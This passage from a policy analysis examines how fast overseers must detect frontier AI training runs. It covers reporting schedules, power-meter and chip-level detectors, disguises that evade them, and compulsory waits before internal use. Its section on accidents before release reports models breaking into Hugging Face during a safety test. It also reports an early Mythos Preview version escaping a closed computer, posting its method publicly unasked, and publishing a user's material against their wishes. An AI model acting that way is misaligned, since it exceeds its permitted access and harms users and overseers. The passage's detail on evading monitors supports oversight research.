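The 40% is an assumption. In Epoch AI's historical data, developers achieved between 20% and 60% of peak speed. An H100 can also work twice as fast if the software uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips could therefore take about 10 to 58 days. An overseer that knows only the number of chips can't predict the end date closely and should plan for the shortest plausible time.

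Developers have already used larger clusters to train larger models in about the same time. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer, considers an H100 about three times as good as an A100. By that ratio, GPT-4's 25,000 A100s were equal to about 8,300 H100s, which would perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, yet its training also took about 100 days. On 100,000 H100s, an operator could repeat GPT-4's training in eight days.

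A flagship run can also cross a legal threshold long before it ends. Suppose an operator spends 100 days on a run of 10^27 FLOP at a steady rate. It passes 10^25 FLOP at the end of the first day and 10^26 at the end of the tenth. With reports every two weeks, an overseer could stop the operator from completing the model, but might not be able to stop it from breaking a 10^26 limit. The overseer has to decide which of these it wants to prevent. If the law sets the threshold low as a precaution, crossing it may do little harm, and the overseer can set its reporting schedule by the length of the full run. If the threshold marks the point where models become dangerous, the overseer has only ten days to get the data and act.

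An operator would need about 32,000 chips to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run between two quarterly reports, 96,000 between monthly reports and 207,000 between fortnightly ones. A 10^25 FLOP run would need a tenth as many.

Honest companies have good reasons not to train this quickly. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for a run of 10^27 FLOP. According to You, tying up about half its chips for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Chips must also exchange results constantly during training, so spreading a run across distant data centres is less efficient than using a single site. Even at a single site, dividing training among more chips eventually wastes some of their speed.

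These reasons apply less to smaller runs. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its computing to serve customers. If all its chips had been H100s, the 280,000 not serving customers could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days, or one of 10^25 FLOP in about one day, at the efficiency assumed here. Such a run would have stopped the company's experiments without disrupting service to customers. Its computing would have cost no more than that of a slower run, since both use the same number of chip-days.

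Companies that rent chips from a cloud provider have a further incentive to keep training runs short, because they pay by the hour, while an owner pays the same amount however long it keeps its chips. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a renter would do best to wait for prices to fall, then train very briefly on many more chips just before its deadline. Their economic limit does not cover this case.

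An operator hiding a forbidden run has the strongest incentive to finish quickly, because every extra day of training gives the overseer another chance to find it. It would also care less about wasted chip time. The lengths of flagship runs therefore show how long an overseer has to detect a run by an operator that behaves normally, but the size of the largest available cluster is a better guide to how little time it might have if the operator is hiding the run.

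### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and Kaplan said in December that some of these set new performance records. According to Radar Digital, he credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers the amount of compute an inadequate guide to what a model can do. Many of the models were well below 10^26 FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心.

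The statement is about the size of the runs, and a small run can still take a long time. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post about the statement, guesses that Anthropic used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s for its Opus 4 models. That many chips would take 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic's runs could have lasted as long as GPT-4's while staying under the limit. Usage reports might have shown them in time, but a rule that began at 10^26 FLOP would not have covered them.

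The commenters mainly disagree about hidden projects. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposed strategy for AI development under which developers would publish their advances in algorithms. Its supporters considered this safe because overseers would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. If a frontier model takes less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller, unmonitored clusters could be enough. 2001zhaozhao concludes that an agreed pause in AI development could not last as long as Plan A assumed.

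Nesov is less alarmed, because Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of the models, and the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more computing. Nesov suggests that the first version of Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and estimates that better methods found in 2026 cut the requirement to about a third. Repeating that model would then still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, would take more. On this view, the important figure is how much computing the dangerous abilities require, which Anthropic's statement doesn't give.

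Nesov's figures are guesses, but they are a fair reply to the claim that compute monitoring has already failed. They are less reassuring about how quickly an overseer needs the data, because better algorithms shorten training runs. With a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, a cluster of 32,000 chips could train an equally capable model using 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, which would take 90 days instead of 271.

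If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 90 days to train today would take 15 days on the same chips next year and 2.5 days the year after. With a threefold gain, it would take 30 days and then 10. The economic limit does not prevent such short runs, because it applies to developers who want the best possible model, and a follower may be content to copy last year's. An overseer that wants to stop followers would have to shorten its reporting interval every year or accept that it will learn of more runs after they end.

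Magic, a company that builds coding models, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times fewer FLOP. The run cost about $0.5 million and took around half as much computing as GPT-3 (2020), or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That much computing would take less than five days on 1,000 H100s. The comparison excludes the reinforcement learning that makes pretrained models useful for most tasks, and DeepSeek's model may have been less efficient than its closed rivals. Still, a run of this size would fall far below the frontier thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in current laws, and below even the 10^24 FLOP limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

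A lower threshold would cover more of these runs but leave less time to catch each one. A 25,000-chip cluster would reach Anthropic's recommended starting point of 10^25 FLOP after 12 days of training, compared with 116 for the higher threshold. An overseer that adopted the lower threshold would need either faster reports or a rule requiring operators to declare such runs in advance.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers limit pretraining loss instead of compute. Each would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models better. A loss limit would account for better algorithms, because a more efficient run reaches the limit with fewer FLOP. But power readings and chip-hours do not reveal a model's loss, so an overseer would also need test results from the developer. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss does not reflect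 reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning.

### Where a run begins and ends

All these durations depend on a run having a clear start and finish. But developers train in stages, reuse old models and test their methods at large scale before the main run. An overseer that counts from the wrong date could think it has months left when it has only days.

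The start of a large run is uncertain because experiments precede it. The Chinese financial news item *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, from 华尔街见闻, reports OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the validation work before one large run now takes as much computing as training an entire model did 18 months earlier. Some of those experiments may themselves exceed a legal threshold. An overseer could also mistake a forbidden run for validation, especially in the run's first days.

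The end of a run is harder to define, because a developer can keep improving a model after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of general ability. An overseer that stopped watching when pretraining ended would have missed the work behind those gains. Epoch AI counts a pretrained model and later versions built on it as one model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count together. It notes that some laws might count each version separately. An operator could then stay under a threshold by splitting its training among several versions.

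Developers can also resume pretraining an existing model. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are both probably doing this, and that Fable 5.2 may be Fable 5 with more training. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models on the company's chart, dated August, September and November 2026. They could be the results of three overlapping runs or one model at three stages. An overseer who saw only chip-hours could not tell which, and would not know whether to expect another finished model in weeks or months.

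A developer can also pause a run by saving the weights and the other data it needs to continue, then resume a month later on different chips. Sevilla and colleagues discuss this as a way to upgrade hardware, but a developer could also use it to make one long run look like several short ones.

An overseer can deal with most of these cases by adding up all the computing used to produce a set of weights, wherever and whenever it took place. The count would start at the first training step whose results survive in the current model and include every later stage. Shavit's hashes would help, because the operator would have to show which earlier weights each job started from. Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, pauses, and then adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning every week. The total reaches the threshold of 10^26 FLOP at the end of the fourth week of reinforcement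 learning. Counted separately, neither stage would have reached it by then, and the reinforcement learning would need another 16 weeks.

Computing can also contribute to a model without changing its weights. In distillation, for example, a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Nesov suspects that Anthropic improved one of its Opus models partly in this way, using Mythos 5. Leaving the larger model out of the count understates the computing that went into the smaller one, but if it is included, every company that trains on another's outputs must add a huge total that it can't verify to its own count.

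Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, avoid the problem by classifying computing by purpose. Their definition covers any substantial use that could make AI more capable, whichever model it contributes to, and they would rather include too much than too little. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does. The shares of computing that Anthropic published for one week in July are similar totals. Such totals need no start or end date but, like Dean and Larsen's fortnightly totals, they do not show which jobs contributed to a particular model.

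Some models may never have a final version. If a developer trained a model continually and released an update every month, the overseer could not use the end of the run as a deadline. It would need other dates, such as when total training compute is expected to cross a threshold or when the next update goes into use.

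## How much activity must be seen before training can be recognised

An overseer can't act on a training run until the data show that it is training, however short the run is. In studies published in 2026, recognition took between a few seconds and a day, depending on where the sensor was and how well the operator disguised the run. A few disguised runs would have gone undetected however long the test lasted.

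### The rhythm of training in a building's power draw

Kimpson and colleagues studied the least intrusive sensor, a single power meter on the supply to a whole data centre. Their detector looks for training's roughly one-second cycle of calculation and communication. All the chips in a run must exchange results before any can continue, so their power draw rises and falls together. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an H100's draw drops by about 80% almost instantly when it stops to communicate. Chips that answer customers' questions don't share a cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

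The rhythm of a real run also drifts. One overheating chip or congested cable can slow every step for seconds or hours. In the simulations, a test for a single fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can track a changing frequency.

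The detector cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. For every frame, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

*V* = (Σ*L* − Σ*J*) / *N*

*N* is the number of frames, *L* is the logarithm of the strength at the chosen frequency relative to the median strength in that frame, and *J* is the number of steps up or down the list of frequencies between one frame and the next. A training run scores well because its rhythm is strong and its frequency changes slowly. Random variation can also be strong in one frame, but its next peak is usually at a distant frequency, so the jumps cancel the gain from its strength. The detector reports training if *V* is above about 0.91, which happens in 1% of simulated windows without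 a main training run.

At that false-alarm rate, the detector found 96% to 100% of undisguised runs in five minutes, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. A one-second average covers about one full cycle, so the highs and lows cancel out, and detection falls to 32%.

### Why a day of evidence beats five minutes

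The strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, so the test still detected it in the other 27%. At that rate, a cluster using the disguise would trigger the test about 78 times over the 288 windows in a day, while a cluster with no main training run would trigger it about three times by chance.

Not every disguised run is that easy to tell apart. At some rhythms, the same disguise left only 1% to 7% of windows detectable, or about 3 to 20 a day. To make use of such weak evidence, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with 5,000 simulated windows without a main training run. If a fraction *p* of those score at least as high, the window counts as evidence of strength:

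*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

A score that only 1% of training-free windows reach gives *e* = 5, and an ordinary score gives between 0.5 and 1. The overseer multiplies the values from successive windows and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Without training, *e* averages 1. If the windows are also independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1%, however long the test runs. The largest possible *e* is about 35, so an obvious run could trigger an alarm after two windows, or ten minutes.

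The test caught 44% of runs that used the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It caught every run that used the next strongest disguise within six hours. Watching for more days would add little, because the evidence did not grow on average for 25 of the 26 runs the test missed. The strongest disguise also slows training, which gives an overseer longer to find the run by other means. In small-scale experiments, it raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93%, which would stretch a 90-day run on the same chips to about 174 days.

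### Counting the false alarms

Suppose an overseer monitors 1,000 clusters. If it tests each one daily with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will get about one false alarm a day. If it instead tests each cluster every five minutes with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will run 288,000 tests a day and get about 2,880 false alarms.

Suppose one of the clusters is running training under the strongest disguise. Daily tests would give investigators an 87% chance of a real alarm that day and about one false alarm, so nearly half of their alarms would be real. Five-minute tests would give them nearly 3,000 alarms, of which about 78, or one in 38, would be real.

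The daily figure assumes that the overseer restarts the test every day. On a cluster without training, the product typically shrinks by about 18% per window and is close to zero by the end of the day. Without a restart, a disguised run that started the next morning would take a long time to bring it back up. Restarting at midnight solves this, but a disguised run that begins at noon may go unnoticed until the following day's test, so recognition could take a day and a half. Staggered tests would shorten the wait but add false alarms.

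### From simulations to real data centres

These detection rates come entirely from simulated power readings. The training part of the simulation follows a model from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which they based on published measurements because data from the newest facilities are not public. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of customer workloads themselves and have not checked it against real readings.

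Some evidence from real facilities suggests that the rhythm is visible outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, an American electricity company, that contained a data-centre cycle repeating about 0.4 times per second, which is within the detector's range. But *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose swings ranged from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The slowest rhythm the detector covers is one cycle every 3.3 seconds. Covering slower rhythms would require longer frames and probably more observation time.

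Other regular loads can also trigger an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that have a similar cycle to training but train no model, including a program unrelated to AI and customer requests that arrive in regular bursts. Even classifiers that used more features of the power signal labelled all five as training at least 97% of the time. Longer observation does not help, because a harmless load with a steady rhythm looks more like training as evidence accumulates. An overseer could keep a list of each site's known harmless rhythms, but would need access to the site to compile it.

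Equipment that protects the grid may weaken the signal even when the operator is not trying to hide anything. *EasyRider* would put batteries and filters in each rack so that demand on the grid changes only gradually. A meter on the building's supply would then detect little rhythm, so the overseer would have to place its sensors closer to the chips.

### Sensors at the chip

Three studies tested chip-level sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and performed 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Rahman and Tajdari applied their detector to the built-in readings of nine types of Nvidia chip, in groups of up to eight. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe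 on one H200, but compared its readings with earlier recordings of the work the operator had declared. This method needs no examples of training and raises an alarm at anything unlike the declared work.

| Study | Observation time | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 5 seconds | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 5 to 30 seconds | 98% accuracy | 43–87% caught |
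| Kimpson | 3 seconds (median delay before an alarm) | All 188 hidden episodes caught | At least 99.9% of 5-second windows caught |

Kimpson's result looks the best, but the study left out the kind of disguise that did most damage in the other two.

Longer observation barely improves these detectors. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was 98.15% accurate with five seconds of readings and 98.21% accurate with 30, and they conclude that a monitor could raise an alert within 15 seconds. But the detector wrongly labelled 3.06% of other work as training, which would produce about 176 false alarms per chip per day if it ran a test every 15 seconds.

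An overseer would therefore have to combine readings from many chips. A frontier run uses thousands at once, so the overseer could wait until most of the chips in a cluster were flagged together. Rahman and Tajdari's results are encouraging, since they caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips. But an unusual harmless program running on the whole cluster might trigger the same false alarm on every chip.

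Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, although the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. At the same rate, a cluster of 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. These alarms are also less informative, because they show only that the chip did something undeclared. A physics simulation would trigger one as readily as a training run, and the overseer would have to ask the operator for an explanation.

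The quality of the reference recordings matters as much as the sensor. With one faulty set, Kimpson's monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. An overseer can expose some such faults by running known training on the chip. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. Recordings also need to cover more than one day. In a rough check, a monitor using recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. An overseer would need to record for several days before it could rely on the monitor's alarms, which take three seconds.

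### Measuring a run and adding up its parts

An alarm shows that a cluster is probably training, but enforcing a FLOP threshold also requires an estimate of how much computing it has done. Power readings are poor evidence of this because the energy used per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden computing that a power record cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's capacity in its declared number format. On Nvidia A100 chips the worst case was 1.16, which can exceed 1 because chips are faster in some number formats than in others. In a case they constructed, the hidden share was 0.41. With extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059.

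If these fractions also held for 32,000 H100s, an operator hiding 0.41 of capacity could reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine days, while one hiding 0.059 would need 61 days. An overseer therefore needs job logs or hashes of the weights, as well as a power meter, to measure a run.

The total is harder to find when an operator splits a run among several accounts or cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to link the parts. Cloud companies would record each job's total operations, its speed and the data traffic between its machines. If any of these exceeded a threshold, the job would count as possible training. With a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold for a single job might be 10^24 FLOP. Software would then add up each customer's jobs, both those that follow one another and those that run at the same time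 and exchange a lot of data. If the total size or speed was too high, an inspector would investigate.

With the speed test, an overseer need not wait for total computation to pass the legal limit. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold low enough that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three or four years. For 10^26 FLOP over three years, the threshold would equal about 2,600 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. Many lawful jobs are larger, but Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections in order to miss fewer runs.

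Proponents of the method argue for it from its logic and give no measured detection rate. It also depends on cloud companies sharing their records with each other or a central body, and Ansari cites a judgement that detection without such sharing is "challenging". The combined total can be only as current as the slowest report, so if one company reports daily and another quarterly, the overseer may wait three months to add up a run that used both. Power readings might link some jobs sooner. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), data centres that share a training job all show its rhythm in their power draw.

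Seferis and Fist's method fails in one case they identify, when the parts of a run exchange almost no data. They thought training this way was unlikely to work for frontier models, since the experiments they cite involved models of at most a billion parameters. More recently, however, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training across many small sites with ordinary internet connections. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reports that such a run could exceed 10^26 FLOP with less than $4 billion of hardware, at sites too small to require monitoring.

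The overseer would then have to find the sites before it could recognise anything on them. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that even a site with 16 H100-equivalents uses about 20 times as much electricity as a typical household. That rules out hiding sites in homes, but some sites among businesses would be found only through physical inspection. Inspection would be slow, but Rahman allows up to two years for such a run, so the overseer would have more time than with a large cluster.

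### What stays on site and what leaves it

Equipment at the data centre can analyse a sensor's readings and send the overseer only a short alert with the cluster, the time and the strength of the evidence.

In practice, readings from chip-level probes must be analysed locally because there are so many of them. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second. At two bytes each, that is 35 gigabytes per chip per day, or 1.1 million gigabytes for 32,000 chips. A lower sampling rate would reduce the total, though it would still be large. Gargiulo and Kulp cut their rate 256-fold and lost only about two percentage points of accuracy.

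A meter for the whole building, taking 20 readings a second, would produce only 3.5 megabytes of data a day, which any connection could carry. The reason to analyse these readings on site is secrecy. The device could store a year of readings in 1.3 gigabytes, so inspectors could later check the evidence behind any alert.

A device that sends only alerts is silent both when nothing is wrong and when it has broken down. It should therefore also send a short signed message at regular intervals to confirm that it is working.

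How quickly an alert needs to leave the site depends on how long recognition takes. If the device recognises an obvious run in ten minutes but alerts are collected only once a day, waiting for collection would make up nearly all of the delay. If a disguised run takes a day to recognise, sending the alert within a minute rather than an hour makes almost no difference. In both cases, the total delay is well within the five days allowed for recognition in the earlier example of a 100-day run. But a million chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in seven hours, and a ten-minute detector would help to stop it only if the alert went out immediately.

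## From finished training to use and release

Once training ends, how long an overseer has left to act depends on who uses the model first. Developers announce a model's release date but seldom disclose when training ended or when their own staff began using the model.

### How long models have waited

| Model | End of training | First internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 | Unknown | 14 March 2023 |
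| Grok-3 (xAI) | Early January 2025 (pretraining) | Unknown | 17 February 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | 18 November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Unknown | 24 February 2026 (early version) | 7 April 2026, to selected partners only |
| "Model 2" (Anthropic) | Unknown | Probably by 15 July 2026 | None planned |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown, but before release | By 5 September 2026 |

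OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it. xAI released Grok-3 about six weeks after its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the end of pretraining. Both companies kept adjusting their models in the meantime, so the gaps would be shorter if measured from the last training step.

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates of the recent models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the company gave selected partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic changed the model's training several times after seeing how it behaved in testing and internal use. Training must therefore have continued after staff began using the model, so the last training step came less than 42 days before the partners got access.

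Developers often announce a model weeks or months after training it, according to an Epoch AI study of how long chips stay in use for frontier training. The few cases with known dates fit this, but Epoch AI mentions it only in passing and gives no figures. An overseer could not safely count on more than a few weeks between the end of training and the announcement.

A shorter gap can rule out a reporting schedule. If recognition, processing and enforcement take 26 days in all, as in the earlier example of a 100-day run, the longest reporting interval that still lets an overseer stop a release is:

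longest interval = length of run + release gap − 26 days

With the 60-day gap assumed in that example, the answer is 134 days. With a 14-day gap, it is 88 days, so quarterly reports could arrive two days too late.

### Less time for outside testers

Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now have far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Large tests have also become more expensive to run. The testers have little power to demand better terms because companies give them access voluntarily.

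The testers' accounts are limited evidence that the gap between the end of training and release is shrinking, because a company might give outsiders access later while spending as long as before on its own tests. They do show that an overseer can't rely on outside testing to delay a release for weeks.

The wait between training and release may be getting longer for the most capable models. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicts that leading companies will increasingly keep their best models to themselves. Releasing a model takes work that doesn't help the company's own research, such as building safeguards against misuse, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners and training the model to make slides. A release could also provoke a public or government reaction if each new model threatened more jobs. A company that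 expects to reach superintelligence first also has less reason to care about this year's sales.

Patel's argument concerns incentives, and companies still earn a great deal from new models. But Anthropic already has at least one model that it plans to use only internally. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the risk report that the company published in August 2026 describes this model, called only "Model 2", and Anthropic considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. If a company never releases a model, the test for stopping a release sets no deadline, and an overseer that relied on it could conclude that there was no hurry.

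### What a company can do with an unreleased model

Among internal uses, AI research worries advocates of slower development most, because a model that speeds up research helps the company build its successor. Model 2 seems well suited to this work. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Its lead on the company's index of general ability was only 1.5 points, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. thezvi suspects Anthropic put less effort into the general skills customers would want.

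OpenAI has described a similar advantage. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, wrote on 5 September that Astra, before its general release, was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that the productivity gain let OpenAI move some plans from mid-2027 to its autumn 2026 developer conference. The remark also advertises the model, and bringing product launches forward by six months doesn't mean that research sped up by the same amount.

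METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has looked for the effect in Anthropic's internal data. It spent about 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, studying the performance of released and unreleased models, computing use, staffing and surveys, and interviewing around 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

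The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the test results, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

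These figures allow a rough estimate of the extra progress a developer would keep if a halt came late. Mythos Preview was in internal use for 42 days before partners received it. At twice the earlier pace, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase, AI would add about 34 days of progress over those 42 days. If the 80% share also held at the ends of METR's range, the extra progress would be between 3 and 64 days. One new model would account for only part of this, since staff would otherwise have used its predecessor. In April, Anthropic attributed the unusually large improvement in Mythos Preview to causes other than AI assistance, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

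METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public version of the risk report came out in August, so even this voluntary disclosure about internal models was weeks old when outsiders read it.

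For an overseer concerned about research, the deadline is therefore the first internal use. Suppose a forbidden run with the same dates as Mythos Preview had begun just after a quarterly delivery on 1 January 2026. The next batch of data would have been ready to examine on 2 April, 37 days after staff got access and five days before the partners did. If enforcement took another 20 days, the overseer would have acted on 22 April, after both groups had access.

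### Accidents and theft before release

Testing can also cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, wrote afterwards that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Hobbhahn expects a capable model with harmful aims to do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training as well.

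Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows how little a short check can find. Before giving staff general access, the company restricted the model to a small group for 24 hours, the first time it had imposed such a delay. The group ran about a dozen quick assessments, such as replaying a week of real requests from Anthropic's programmers and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The group found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

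The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that, when staff used the model for longer tasks. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. A tester told one version to try to escape from a closed computer and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Another version published a user's technical material on the open internet against the user's wishes. Anthropic believes the models were trying to complete their tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden aims. In hindsight, the company considers the risk manageable, but it admits it did not know how large the risk was when it first gave staff the model.

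Weights can be stolen even earlier, because copies are saved during training. American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks, partly to give itself time to secure its weights, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. An overseer worried about theft would have to stop a run before the saved copies were worth stealing, so waiting until release or the first day of internal use would be too late.

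### Proposals for a compulsory wait

A rule could make companies wait between finishing a model and using it. Amodei's five principles for American legislation include "speed limits" to prevent a cycle in which AI systems build ever better successors without human guidance. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the proposed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for its own AI research.

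Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The commitment covers models that advance the frontier, and it bars only using them for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Staff could still use a new model for other work during the two weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes the full commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and considers it hopelessly inadequate.

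annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, would block all internal use except safety tests. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the model, and could use that checkpoint only after a fixed number of days. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems with more capable models take longer to find, such as those that appear when many copies work together. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use a named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

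AI Futures Project suggests a wait of perhaps nine months before developers may use a model to assist with AI research. They would probably have released the model by then, so the public would encounter it before it helped build the next one. Patel would require at least 90 days of public use before a company could use a model to develop its successor.

Some employees would object that their companies' best models are too dangerous for the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports such fears at both companies. Patel replies that a model whose safeguards are too weak for public use is even less fit to build its successor. This reply is persuasive if the fear is that the company can't monitor the model, but less so if the fear is deliberate misuse, since a company's researchers are much less likely than some members of the public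 to want help with a biological weapon. Patel would allow companies time to build safeguards before release, and accepts that a released model might refuse to help outsiders with advanced AI research.

Most of these proposals aim to slow research, but a short wait may not slow it much. Gould and Bostock tested this with AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were limited because researchers kept using the previous AI system, which was only slightly worse. These results depend on the progress model's assumptions about how quickly AI could automate research.

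Developers would lose more ground during a longer wait if their rivals did not wait too. AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, so a nine-month wait could exceed it. The group argues that pacing would also slow China, whose developers learn from American models and methods, and that the United States could speed up again if it were about to fall behind.

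### How a wait changes the reporting deadline

A compulsory wait would give an overseer more time even if it barely slowed research. If nobody may use a model for research until the wait ends, the length of the wait replaces the release gap in the earlier formula. The results below again allow 26 days for recognition, processing and enforcement.

| Wait after training | Longest reporting interval, 100-day run | Longest reporting interval, 9-day run |
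|---|---|---|
| None | 74 days | Too late even with streaming |
| 14 days | 88 days | Too late even with streaming |
| 60 days | 134 days | 43 days |
| 90 days | 164 days | 73 days |
| Nine months | 348 days | 257 days |

Anthropic's two weeks would hardly change which reporting schedule to choose. With a 60-day wait, monthly reports would be enough even for the nine-day run of 10^25 FLOP, which otherwise ends before the overseer can act. The wait would not protect against theft, because someone who copied the weights on the first day of a 90-day wait could use them three months before their owner was allowed to.

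The gain also depends on when the wait begins. Under annawang's rule, each checkpoint has its own wait, and the developer may keep training during it. If the developer filed a checkpoint's hash on day 80 of a 100-day run, a 14-day wait would let staff use that checkpoint on day 94, before training had ended. The overseer's deadline would be day 94 instead of day 114, and the longest interval would fall from 88 days to 68. A rule that counted only from the final checkpoint would keep the deadline at day 114, but staff would have to do without intermediate versions that they now use.

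An operator that hides a run will not file a hash or follow a waiting period, so the intervals in the table don't apply to it. The extra time is most useful with companies that generally follow the rules. Such a company might undercount its FLOP, dispute whether a run needed approval, or find that a model was much more capable than declared. The overseer could then investigate before the model was put to use. For secret runs, the overseer would have to assume that internal use might begin during training.

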